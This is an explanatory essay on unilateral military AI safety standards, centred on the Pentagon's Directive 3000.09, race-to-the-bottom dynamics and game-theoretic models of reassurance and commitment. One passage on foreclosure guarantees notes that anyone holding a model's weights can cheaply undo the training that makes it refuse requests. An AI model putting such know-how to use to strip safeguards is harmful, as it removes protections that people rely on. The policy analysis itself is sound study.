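# Unilateral Military AI Safety Standards: Do They Invite Reciprocity or Exploitation?

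## What are unilateral military AI safety standards, and what race are they meant to prevent?

A unilateral military AI safety standard is a limit or safety requirement that a state puts on its own forces' use of artificial intelligence without waiting for other states to accept the same. The best-known one is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets rules for how the US military develops, tests and uses weapons that can pick their own targets. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who held the same post a decade later, approved a revised one in January 2023. No treaty obliged either of them to do it. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a further update. (The department, often called the Pentagon after its headquarters, has also used the name Department of War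 since September 2025.)

People disagree about how such rules affect rivals. Supporters hope that when one state visibly keeps to a minimum safety standard, others can do the same, and nobody has to cut safety to keep up. Sceptics expect the careful state to fall behind careless ones.

### What a standard can contain

Most of what such standards might contain concerns testing, human judgment, approval, or the means to stop a weapon, and the Pentagon's directive covers all four. Engineers must check a weapon's hardware and software, then test it in realistic conditions against an opponent who takes countermeasures. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that US officials keep flexible on purpose and that does not require manual control of each shot. Certain autonomous weapons also need senior review, in which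 top Pentagon officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before it enters operational use. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request more instructions.

Safety here means limiting risk rather than eliminating it. The Department of Defense aims to reduce unintended engagements, meaning force used against people or objects that nobody meant to target, "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive does not ban lethal autonomous weapons. Contrary to a number of news reports, US policy allows the military to develop and use them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

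A unilateral standard applies from the day a government issues it, whatever rivals do, and the same government can change it. That separates it from three other instruments:

| Instrument | Who accepts it | Does it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral standard | One state, for its own forces | No |
| Conditional pledge | One state | Yes: the promise holds only if, or only while, others show the same restraint |
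| Joint declaration | Several states endorse one text | They act together, but take on no legal duty to each other |
| Treaty | The states that join | Yes: each owes the others compliance under international law |

The US-led Political Declaration of 2023 is a joint declaration. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought a Pentagon policy was not enough by itself, so it urged the United States to pass national law and work for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

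Senior US officials have said that the country may be "compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service. So the choice of which weapons to build depends partly on what rivals do, while the rules for testing and approving them do not.

### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The Pentagon classifies these weapons much more by what the human operator does than by how sophisticated the software is. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar emitters by itself since the early 1990s, arguably meets this definition.

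An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one that lets a person intervene and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. It can attack without that person's approval. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones this way, with an "operator on the loop".

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A "specific target group" means a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, rather than tanks in general. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens. The drones could then adjust their flight after losing the radio signal and detonate on impact without further help.

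Military writers often describe the three arrangements as having a human "out of", "on" or "in" the loop. The same machine can move between them. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still make the final decision before an Altius drone strikes. That would make the Altius, which is sold as operator-supervised, a semi-autonomous weapon in practice. The classification therefore depends on orders and settings as well as engineering, and a rival can't see the orders or settings by looking at the drone.

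### The race to the bottom

A race to the bottom is a competition in which each side cuts safety because it expects the other to, leaving both worse off than if both had been careful. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described the military version in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). The argument is that safety measures take time or reduce performance, each side fears falling behind, and neither can see how careful the other is, so both cut safety.

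The easiest step to support is that safety involves trade-offs. Building equipment to military specifications often makes it tougher but larger, heavier or harder to use, and testing takes time that programmes are short of. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. However, the V-22 had no foreign competitor, and its programme manager blamed a funding deadline. The case is good evidence that militaries drop tests when they are in a hurry, but it doesn't show whether rivals cause the hurry.

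Recent American documents express the fear of falling behind more directly. In a January 2026 strategy for the Department of War, Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what its users intend.) He listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes his later remarks that such barriers now count as "operational risks". These statements nearly set out the second step of the argument as policy, at least for one competitor.

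Governments also have trouble seeing how carefully their rivals test AI systems. They can count a rival's ships and missiles but not the hours it spent testing software, and they are unwilling to publish every technical detail of their own tests. Even a weapon's use in battle may not settle how it operated. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against retreating forces and supply convoys without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this. If outsiders cannot agree on what a weapon did, they are unlikely to agree on how carefully its makers tested it. Without a way to check, governments become suspicious. A US national security commission, which Scharre quotes, thought Russia and China were likely to field AI systems tested less rigorously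 than American ones.

Competition can lead two states to skip safety trials even if neither wants that outcome. Suppose each has a new drone that needs two more years of trials. By skipping them, a state gains a lead if its rival completes its own trials and avoids falling behind if its rival skips them too. So both skip the trials, neither gains a lead, and each now has unreliable drones operating near the other's forces. An accident can also hurt states that had no part in the decision. *International Races for Risky Technologies*, a draft of November 2022, draws on older research to argue that such spillovers and competition together produce the race to the bottom. It also cites an earlier warning that the riskiest time comes immediately after AI makes a new capability possible, which is when a hurried state would deploy it.

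A state in such a race may cut human control rather than testing. In 2016 Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked how the United States would respond if competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, even if the decisions were bad. Scharre compares this with automated trading, where fast algorithms have contributed to sudden market crashes. Financial regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too quickly. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to create any similar safeguard themselves.

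The argument's weak point is that commanders want weapons that work and stay under their control, and a drone that attacks the wrong target gives nobody an advantage. For the race to happen, fear of a rival has to outweigh that interest. Scharre thinks it can, partly because armed forces tolerate accidents that other employers would not. From 2006 to 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 US service members, nearly a third of all deaths in the force. Slow procurement gives little protection either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to operational deployment, and still entered production before its first test flight.

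Some scholars doubt that military AI is a race. Scharre pointed out that AI research took only about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget in fiscal year 2020, far from the runaway spending of an arms race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, add that the competition has no finish line and that a leader's knowledge quickly leaks to competitors. All three still warn that believing in a race can push people to cut back on safety.

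### Commitment devices

If the problem comes from what each side expects of the other, a state might reduce it by limiting its own options in advance. A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes going back on a course of action or makes it difficult. For example, someone who does not trust themselves to save for a house can put the money in an account that charges a penalty for early withdrawal. The penalty is useful because it makes the saver less likely to take the money out.

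The military example comes from Thomas Schelling, who shared the 2005 economics prize for research on conflict and cooperation. A general may be wise to burn the bridges behind his own troops, according to the committee's background paper on the Nobel Prize (2018) website. While the bridges stand, the enemy can hope that a hard push will make the troops retreat. Once the bridges are gone, the enemy has to expect a fight and may decide not to attack. Having fewer choices helps the general only if the enemy knows the bridges are gone.

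A safety standard works this way only if a state suffers for breaking it and rivals know that it does. Publication meets the second condition, but the first is more doubtful, since the officials who issue a department's directive can also rewrite or waive it. The standard also differs from the general's commitment to fight, which makes attacking him less attractive. A state that commits to testing its drones for two more years is committing to hold back, and a hostile rival might find that very attractive.

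### Three aims

Whether that matters depends on what the standard is for. One aim is to prevent a state's own accidents, which is the reason the Pentagon gave when it reissued the directive in 2023. This aim does not require other states to cooperate, because a drone that does not fire on friendly troops is worth having even if every rival is reckless.

A second aim is to reassure rivals that the state is not cutting corners on safety, so that they feel less pressure to do the same. This works only if rivals believe what they read. Scharre suggests that a costly signal, such as spending on test facilities, may persuade them better than a statement of principles, because a state with other intentions would find it too expensive to imitate. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, Schelling was also interested in how short-run concessions can build the confidence needed for long-term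 cooperation.

The third aim is to set a norm for how responsible militaries behave, one that reaches beyond any single rival. Hicks had something like this in mind in 2023 when she spoke of remaining "the global leader" in safety as well as in new systems, as quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive* (Edwards, 2023).

A standard can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Rigorous but secret tests prevent accidents but reassure nobody, which is one reason to take seriously Human Rights Watch's request that the Pentagon make its weapons reviews transparent. Many governments can endorse a vaguely worded standard, but few engineers can test against it. In 2021, Scharre credited the United States with doing more than any other nation to advance norms for military AI, but the same article cites a 2019 assessment by the research organisation RAND that found the Pentagon's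 testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

The dispute over unilateral standards is mostly about how rivals will respond, and there are two predictions. The first is reciprocity, in which rivals adopt the same minimum standards. They see a state keep to its tests and approvals and conclude that they can do the same without falling behind, which eases the pressure on both sides to cut those safeguards. Scharre's advice that states strengthen their own testing while encouraging others to do likewise relies on the hope that rivals will reciprocate.

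According to the second view, rivals exploit the minimum standard by fielding weapons sooner and turning the careful state's delay into a military advantage. Trump took a position close to this in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the order to update the directive. He blamed earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI while competitors deployed theirs "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", though he named no case in which a competitor had gained from an American rule. A rival that ignores the standard exploits it only if its untested weapons work well enough to give it an advantage.

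## How could one state's limit on itself change what a rival does?

Whether a rival matches a safety standard or exploits it depends partly on why it would skip its own tests. It may skip them only because it expects other states to skip theirs, or it may want the lead it would gain by rushing, even if it were certain that others would be careful. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) described two games that distinguish the frightened state from the ambitious one.

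In the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau, hunters who work together catch a stag and all eat well. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a poorer meal, and the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but each will chase a rabbit if he suspects that someone else is about to. Reassurance can keep the hunters together because doubt is their only problem. It doesn't solve a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other even when he is sure the other will be loyal. Both players therefore betray.

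Jervis's title refers to the wider problem that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. He cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain an advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off, and if both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no change in its position. The memorandum recommended building, but it left out the possibility that neither country would build. A planner who leaves out the same possibility for drones will always find a reason to rush.

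### A worked example

The numbers that follow are hypothetical. Two states are developing armed drones, and each chooses whether to finish its safety tests or to rush. One state, the leader, has published a standard. Its rival is either reassurable or exploiting. A reassurable rival most prefers that both states finish their tests, and it rushes only out of fear. An exploiting rival most prefers to rush while the leader finishes its tests.

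| What happens | Payoff to a reassurable rival | Payoff to an exploiting rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 4 | 4 |
| The rival rushes while the leader is careful | 3 | 5 |
| Both rush | 2 | 2 |
| The rival is careful while the leader rushes | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability the rival assigns to the leader being careful. The rival's expected payoff from care is then 4p. For a reassurable rival, the expected payoff from rushing is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Care is at least as good as rushing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3. A reassurable rival that puts the chance at 60 percent expects 2.4 from care and 2.6 from rushing, so it rushes, even though it prefers mutual care to any other outcome. If its estimate rises to 70 percent, it expects 2.8 from care and 2.7 from rushing, so this modest change in belief is enough to make it finish its tests.

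For an exploiting rival, rushing has an expected payoff of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Care would be at least as good only if p were 2 or more, which is impossible because p is a probability. In a single round, therefore, no standard makes this rival careful, however sure it is that the leader will show restraint.

A leader can change a rival's potential losses as well as its beliefs. Jervis thought that what a state would lose by being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly, and that its rival can sometimes reduce this loss. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both sides would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, because a less vulnerable Soviet Union would have less to fear. A leader in drone safety might do something similar by sharing its testing methods. If that help raises the rival's payoff for being the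 only careful side from 0 to 1, a reassurable rival will be careful once p reaches 1/2. Jervis also warned that a rival can use its new protection as a shield for hostile acts. Better testing would also give the rival more reliable drones.

### When does going first pay?

Suppose both sides would rush without a standard, giving the leader a payoff of 2, and that the leader can publish a standard its rival fully believes. A reassurable rival will match the standard, giving the leader 4, while an exploiting rival will rush, giving the leader 0. If q is the chance that the rival is reassurable, the leader's average payoff from publishing is 4q, which is more than 2 when q is greater than 1/2.

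Care also has benefits that don't depend on the rival, such as fewer soldiers killed by their own side's drones. If s is the value of those benefits, a careful leader gets 4q + s, and the threshold for q falls to (2 − s)/4. If s is 1, a one-in-four chance that the rival is reassurable is enough. If s is 2 or more, the leader loses nothing by adopting the standard, even if the rival is certain to exploit it.

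Both thresholds depend on the leader's judgement of its rival, and Jervis gives examples of governments that judged badly. In the example's terms, British leaders in the 1930s set q too high. Partly because of their views about the causes of the First World War, they believed Hitler had limited grievances that they could satisfy. France perhaps set q too low in the 1920s, when it kept a larger army than Britain did and reacted quickly to German assertiveness, which may have fed the hostility it feared.

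A leader does worst when it keeps its standard but fails to convince anyone. If a rival that could be reassured sees only a 60 percent chance that the leader is really being careful, the rival rushes. The leader then bears the burden of restraint without getting the response that restraint could have brought, and ends up with 0 plus whatever its own care is worth.

### Making restraint believable

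A rival has good reason to be sceptical, because the leader may itself be an exploiting state. Such a leader would most like to publish a standard, wait for its rival to slow down, and then rush for a payoff of 5. The rival learns little from the announcement alone, since either kind of leader would make it.

Schelling's theory of commitment offers some ways around this. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described a US government negotiating over tariffs or foreign aid. If its officials are free to accept any terms, the other side can hold out, expecting them to give way. But if a statute fixes the American position and Congress plainly won't meet in time to change it, the other side knows the officials cannot give way. By the same reasoning, a safety rule in a statute should convince a rival more than one that a department can rewrite.

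Schelling also warned that visible loopholes weaken a commitment. A state that wants others to believe a threat should leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying it out. Discretion weakens a promise of restraint in the same way. For example, the Pentagon's rule calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment," so a rival will struggle to tell when an American commander has broken it.

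Some promises are hard to check even when the wording is strict. Schelling's examples include a teacher who agrees to keep politics out of class and a country that agrees to promote exports "as much as possible". The two sides may then have to tie the bargain to something they can observe, even if it isn't what they care about. A rival that cannot see a drone's software tests might still observe that two years passed between the drone's first public flight and its arrival in combat units. The delay would be some evidence of good testing, though weak.

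Much of this theory grew out of the problem of making threats believable. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, recounts how the United States after 1945 needed to convince others that it would go to war over distant interests, and how Schelling proposed that states tie their hands. A safety standard is a promise of restraint, and Schelling explained why promises need support too. A company's legal "right" to be sued lets it make promises that lenders can believe, since nobody would lend money to a company that could ignore its debts. A state that promises a rival it will test its own drones has no court to enforce the promise, so it needs some other penalty for breaking it.

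### Tying hands and sinking costs

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty for breaking a commitment later, usually "audience costs", the punishment that voters or other governments inflict on a leader who goes back on a public commitment. A leader sinks costs by spending resources now that cannot be recovered, whatever happens next. In Fearon's model of foreign policy threats and commitments, leaders do better on average by tying hands.

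The difference matters even more for restraint, as the worked example shows. Suppose a leader burns money to prove its good faith, and the rival responds by being careful. A reassurable leader gains 2, because it gets 4 from mutual care instead of 2 from mutual rushing. An exploiting leader gains 3, because it gets 5 instead of 2. The exploiting leader would therefore burn any amount that the reassurable leader would, so the rival can't tell from the burnt money which kind of leader it faces.

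A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the penalty is t, an exploiting leader with a careful rival gets 5 − t from rushing and 4 from care, so any penalty above 1 is enough to make it keep its promise. The penalty must exceed 2 to keep the leader careful even when its rival rushes. A penalty that large makes the promise very believable, but it also takes away the leader's best response to an exploiting rival.

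Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reached a similar conclusion about a much bigger promise. They asked how the United States could convince its adversaries that, if it got very powerful AI well before anyone else, it would not use it to threaten their survival. An aggressive state would accept the same sunk costs as a restrained one and wait, because it has more to gain from keeping its adversaries calm. Tying hands seemed more promising to them in principle, but they doubted that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country appeared to benefit. That doubt applies to drone safety too, although voters might be angrier if the broken promise led to the deaths of American troops.

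A single act often works in more than one way. Slantchev argues that military moves such as mobilisation both sink costs and tie hands, because they are expensive at the time and change what the state will want to do later. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Kai Quek, 2020) adds two further types, based on when the state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct affects that cost. The military AI examples in this table are illustrations.

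| Mechanism | When the state pays | How its later conduct affects the cost | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking costs | Now | Not at all | Scrapping a batch of untested drones |
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that allies would punish it for breaking |
| Instalment costs | Later | Not at all | A long contract for independent testers |
| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | A test range that is useful only to a state that tests |

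Quek's example of instalment costs is an American nuclear base abroad. The United States pays once to build it and then every year to guard and maintain it. His example of reducible costs is a programme of bomb shelters, which are expensive to build but save lives if the state carries out its threat to fight. Patell and Guest adapted the idea to restraint. A state could place assets in escrow with a third party and get them back only if it kept its promise.

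Quek's scheme helps explain why spending on test facilities might persuade rivals better than a statement of principles, as Scharre suggests. If the spending brought no later benefit, an exploiting state could do it too. But a test range is worth very little to a state unless it uses it. In the example, if using the range is worth more than 1, even an exploiting leader with a careful rival would rather test than rush. The benefit of using the range afterwards does more to make the promise believable than the money spent building it.

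Patell and Guest give two reasons why that kind of support can disappear. The first is a shift in power, because a penalty that matters between equals may look trivial to a state that has pulled far ahead. This is a serious objection to promises about AI systems that could dominate the world, but a milder one for drones, since even a state with the best drones still needs allies and trade. The second is a change in the state's aims, when new leaders take over or the same leaders want new things. Jervis made this point in 1978, writing that decision makers "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". Trump's order to update his predecessor's version of the Pentagon's directive is an example.

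A state could try to avoid both problems by making the forbidden act impossible, as the general does when he burns his bridges. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For AI, it might mean building systems that lack certain abilities or that refuse certain requests. But software is easier to restore than a bridge. A drone that cannot choose its own targets today might be able to do so after an update. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse. An adversary would also need to be confident that the state had no other, secret system.

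### Reassurance by taking risks

Exposure to risk might separate the two kinds of leader if money alone doesn't. Andrew Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other when they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A state that prefers mutual care has a reason to go first even if its rival may take advantage, while a state that prefers to exploit gives up more by being careful when its rival is careful too, because it loses a chance to cheat. A leader's restraint is therefore persuasive when it leaves the leader open to exploitation for a time.

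Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report counts statements and actions as costly signals if backing down would hurt the sender politically, financially or in reputation. This definition fits tying hands better than sinking costs. The report also describes tensions between transparency, privacy and security. A drone's most convincing test records might also show a rival how to jam or deceive the drone.

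In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage expects that without a reliable way to show their AI poses no threat, militaries and companies will cut more corners on safety in a race to the bottom. This is the reassurable rival's problem, where p stays below 2/3 because nobody has a good way to raise it.

### Restraint without a treaty

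A rival must be able to recognise and copy a limit as well as believe it. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) suggested that much arms control might never involve a treaty. A state would limit itself, let the other side see it, and continue for as long as the other side did something comparable. He and Morton Halperin developed this kind of thinking in their 1961 book, *Strategy and Arms Control*. The later article *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* describes the process as trying to influence another state's choices through behaviour instead of diplomatic exchanges.

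Schelling saw this process in the Cold War. American and Soviet bombers on patrol seemed to stay behind certain lines that the two governments had never negotiated, because crossing them would alarm the other side. Neither side needed to trust the other. Schelling even thought that pretending to trust would get in the way, since each side had to see that the other was holding back out of self-interest.

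Such limits have to be simple. Schelling argued that two rivals are more likely to settle on "no nuclear weapons" than on a particular size of bomb, because neither can explain the details to the other. The same applies to standards for military AI. A rule that a person approves every strike has an obvious boundary, at least on paper, but if a rule requires "appropriate" judgment, a foreign general staff could not tell where the boundary lies without an explanation.

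The rival also has to understand the reason for the limit. Schelling imagined America building more missile submarines because they were hard to destroy and so reduced the pressure to fire early. The Soviets might have noticed only that America was building more missiles. Heavy spending on drone tests could cause the same confusion, since reliable drones are also better weapons. Schelling's remedy was for a government to argue its reasons seriously at home, for example in budget debates, where its enemy could follow them. *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted in Isegoria's *Don’t speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026), gives the same advice. A directive to a department's own engineers has an advantage over a speech to foreigners because the engineers have to act on it.

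The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more active approach. In a 1961 talk to Tocsin, a Harvard student group, he argued that every hostile move in the Cold War provoked a similar one, and that a peaceful move might also be matched. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he wanted actions, such as withdrawing from some foreign bases, that were peaceful in themselves and offered "a template for equivalent activities on the other side". He expected words to be misunderstood until actions made their meaning clear.

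In a book the next year Osgood called his plan GRIT, for a "graduated and reciprocated, unilaterally initiated, tension-decreasing system". Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his ground rules, which amount to this procedure:

1. Plan a series of steps that differ in kind and place, from science and trade to law and arms, so that the opponent cannot predict the next one.
2. Announce each step before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and openly ask for some response in kind.
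3. Carry it out sincerely, because allies and enemies will soon see through a pretence.
4. Keep the series going for a considerable time, even if the opponent doesn't respond at once or a crisis breaks out elsewhere.
5. Take larger risks only as the opponent reciprocates.

A state that applied GRIT to military AI might first publish its approval procedure, then invite foreign officers to watch a safety trial, and then delay fielding one type of drone, asking for a response each time. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, sets standing rules for one department and contains no next step that depends on what a rival does.

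Researchers at Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control, who studied "reciprocal unilateral measures" in 1990 and 1991, had a more practical reason to recommend coordinated unilateral steps (CISAC, 1998). With the Cold War over, the superpowers could cut their arsenals faster than diplomats could finish a detailed treaty, but they still needed to coordinate to avoid upsetting the balance between them. Military software also changes faster than treaties do, so the same argument applies, although software updates are much harder to count than missiles.

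### Conditional and unconditional restraint

Osgood's rules combine unconditional and conditional restraint. The leader must continue its restraint for some time even if the rival doesn't respond, but must not take larger risks until the rival reciprocates. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an essay on his approach, distinguishes it from unilateral disarmament, in which one side gives up its weapons whatever its opponent does. This difference matters most when the rival is exploiting the leader's restraint.

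An exploiting rival that faces an unconditionally careful leader gets 5 by rushing and 4 by being careful. It faces the same choice every round, so it never has a reason to stop rushing. Suppose instead that the leader is careful only while its rival is, and that both are exploiting types that would cheat by rushing in a single round. They play repeatedly, and each values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff today, where δ is between 0 and 1. Each takes k periods to notice the other cheating, and then rushes forever.

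A state that stays careful gets 4 in every period, while one that cheats gets 5 for k periods and 2 in every later one. If each period counts δ times as much as the one before, cheating yields a weighted average of 5(1 − δ^k) + 2δ^k. Mutual care lasts if this average is no more than 4, which simplifies to δ^k ≥ 1/3.

At δ = 0.9, cheating is worthwhile only if it goes unnoticed for more than ten periods. The limit falls to four periods at 0.8 and one at 0.5. Two states that would never be careful in a single round can therefore keep each other careful for years if they care about the future and detect cheating soon enough. A government that fears a war next spring puts little weight on later periods, so even quick detection may not be enough to keep it careful.

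Splitting a bargain into small parts also helps. Schelling imagined two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first risks being cheated out of a million. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one small gift, and each can stop as soon as the other does. Jervis likewise thought wars would be more common if international politics were not mostly a series of small transactions. He added that inspection could help in a similar way by giving early warning.

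Conditional restraint can break down when a state misjudges whether its rival has complied. *Arms Races and Cooperation* lists several sources of uncertainty, including deliberate deception, poor intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. Any of them could make an honest state appear to be cheating. As the dispute over the Kargu-2 suggests, a rival could easily mistake a malfunction for a broken promise and abandon its own standard in response. The rule in the example allows no return to restraint after a violation, so mutual care would then end for good. A rule that allowed for a mistake or two would last longer, but it would also let a state cheat more before its rival responded.

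The threat to stop being careful must also be believable. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling discussed threats that a state would not want to carry out when the time came, and a threat to skip one's own safety tests can be one of them. If care by itself is worth more than 2 to the leader, the leader would rather stay careful even while its rival rushes, and a shrewd rival will know this. Carrying out the threat would also be unwise, because it would mean sending the state's own soldiers out with unreliable drones.

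The leader would do better to keep the tests unconditional and attach conditions to something else, such as how many autonomous weapons it fields or where it sends them. It could then field more weapons in response to a rival without making any single weapon less safe. US officials already have half of such a policy, since they have warned that competitors might force the country to build lethal autonomous weapons, but they have not promised to hold back if competitors do the same.

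### Cheap and expensive standards

Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book, that some threats are persuasive by nature while others have to be made persuasive. Churchill's statement that the British would fight on the beaches was the first kind, and nobody supposed that he had checked his calculations before making it. A promise to test one's own drones is similarly easy for rivals to believe, because every army wants weapons that work. For the same reason, the promise reveals little about whether an army means to exploit anyone, since an aggressor wants working weapons too.

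To reveal more, the standard has to require a sacrifice that an exploiting state would refuse to make. But Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's theory in the laboratory, note that for a signal to be useful, the sacrifice must also be small enough for a well-meaning state to risk. Adding an early round to the worked example shows how narrow the range between these two limits can be.

In this version, the leader may also be either reassurable or exploiting. Its rival is reassurable and has a 50% chance of being careful in the early round. In the later round, the rival will be careful only if it saw the leader being careful in the early round. The later round uses the payoffs in the table at the start, and the early round's payoffs are w times as large, so a higher w means more is at stake early. An exploiting leader that is careful early will rush later. Each cell below gives the leader's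 expected total over both rounds.

| Early stake (w) | Reassurable leader: care early / rush early | Exploiting leader: care early / rush early | Who is careful early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 / 4.5 | 7 / 5.5 | Both |
| 3 | 10 / 9.5 | 11 / 12.5 | Only the reassurable leader |
| 5 | 14 / 14.5 | 15 / 19.5 | Neither |

When the early stake is 1, both kinds of leader are careful, so a thoughtful rival has no reason to trust a careful leader any more than before. This is a weakness of the small steps that Osgood and Schelling recommended, because an exploiting state can take them too and wait for a step where cheating is worthwhile. Publishing a set of principles is about as small a step as a state can take, since the state gives up very little by doing it.

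When the stake is 3, an exploiting leader would rather take its gains early, so the rival can tell from a leader's care which kind it is facing. But if the rival rushes in the early round, the careful leader gets 0, when it could have had 6 by rushing too. Holding back a finished weapon during a crisis might be a step of this kind, and a defence minister would find it hard to justify if the rival fielded its own. When the stake is 5, even a well-meaning leader will not take that risk.

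The range also depends on how much trust there is at the start. When trust is low, the states that most need reassurance are the least able to give it. If the leader thinks the rival has only a one-in-four chance of being careful early, a reassurable leader refuses any stake above 1.6, while an exploiting leader keeps imitating it until the stake reaches about 1.7. No single step is then both large enough to convince the rival and safe enough for a reassurable leader to take.

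## What does the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons require?

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which keeps much of the 2012 text, sets requirements for how US forces design, test and approve autonomous weapons. It leaves the hardest judgments to senior officials, who make them in private. How much a rival can learn from the directive depends on what it requires of the Pentagon.

### Why the Pentagon wrote it

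Both versions are meant to make failures rarer and less harmful, especially those that could lead a weapon to attack the wrong target. The Department of Defense uses the word "failure" broadly, to include problems caused by coding errors, operators' mistakes, jamming, decoys and enemy tampering with the supply chain. A missile that chases an enemy decoy has failed in this sense even if its software ran as designed.

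Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the directive's 2023 reissue, told reporters that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. "The release here was driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). He described the changes as fairly minor.

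When it announced the updated directive, the Department of Defense called itself a "transparent global leader" in responsible policies on military autonomy and AI, and its news story on the update dated that leadership from the first directive in 2012. The directive itself doesn't make these claims. It mentions foreign forces mainly as adversaries whose countermeasures a weapon must withstand, and foreign governments as possible buyers. It doesn't require anyone to show test results to another state or to consider whether other states will follow the American example.

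### Rules for every covered weapon

The general rules apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, including the many that never need senior review.

The directive's best-known rule, on "appropriate levels of human judgment", kept its wording in 2023, and American diplomats have built their position at the United Nations around it. A US government white paper of August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, explains that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The judgment concerns how, when, where and why forces will use the weapon, so a commander can exercise it before launch. An officer who sends an autonomous drone over a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships might satisfy the rule without seeing the target. The same officer might need to approve each shot over a city, though the directive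 doesn't settle either case.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would add some detail. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to allow human supervision, let operators step in or stop an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the draft still doesn't spell out what human judgment would look like. Both accounts can be right, because the requirements mostly describe equipment, and a commander could have all of it and still approve an attack with little thought.

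The testing rules are more concrete. They require realistic trials, which for a drone that recognises tanks could include an opposing team that hides its tanks under nets, sets out inflatable copies and jams the radio link. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour.

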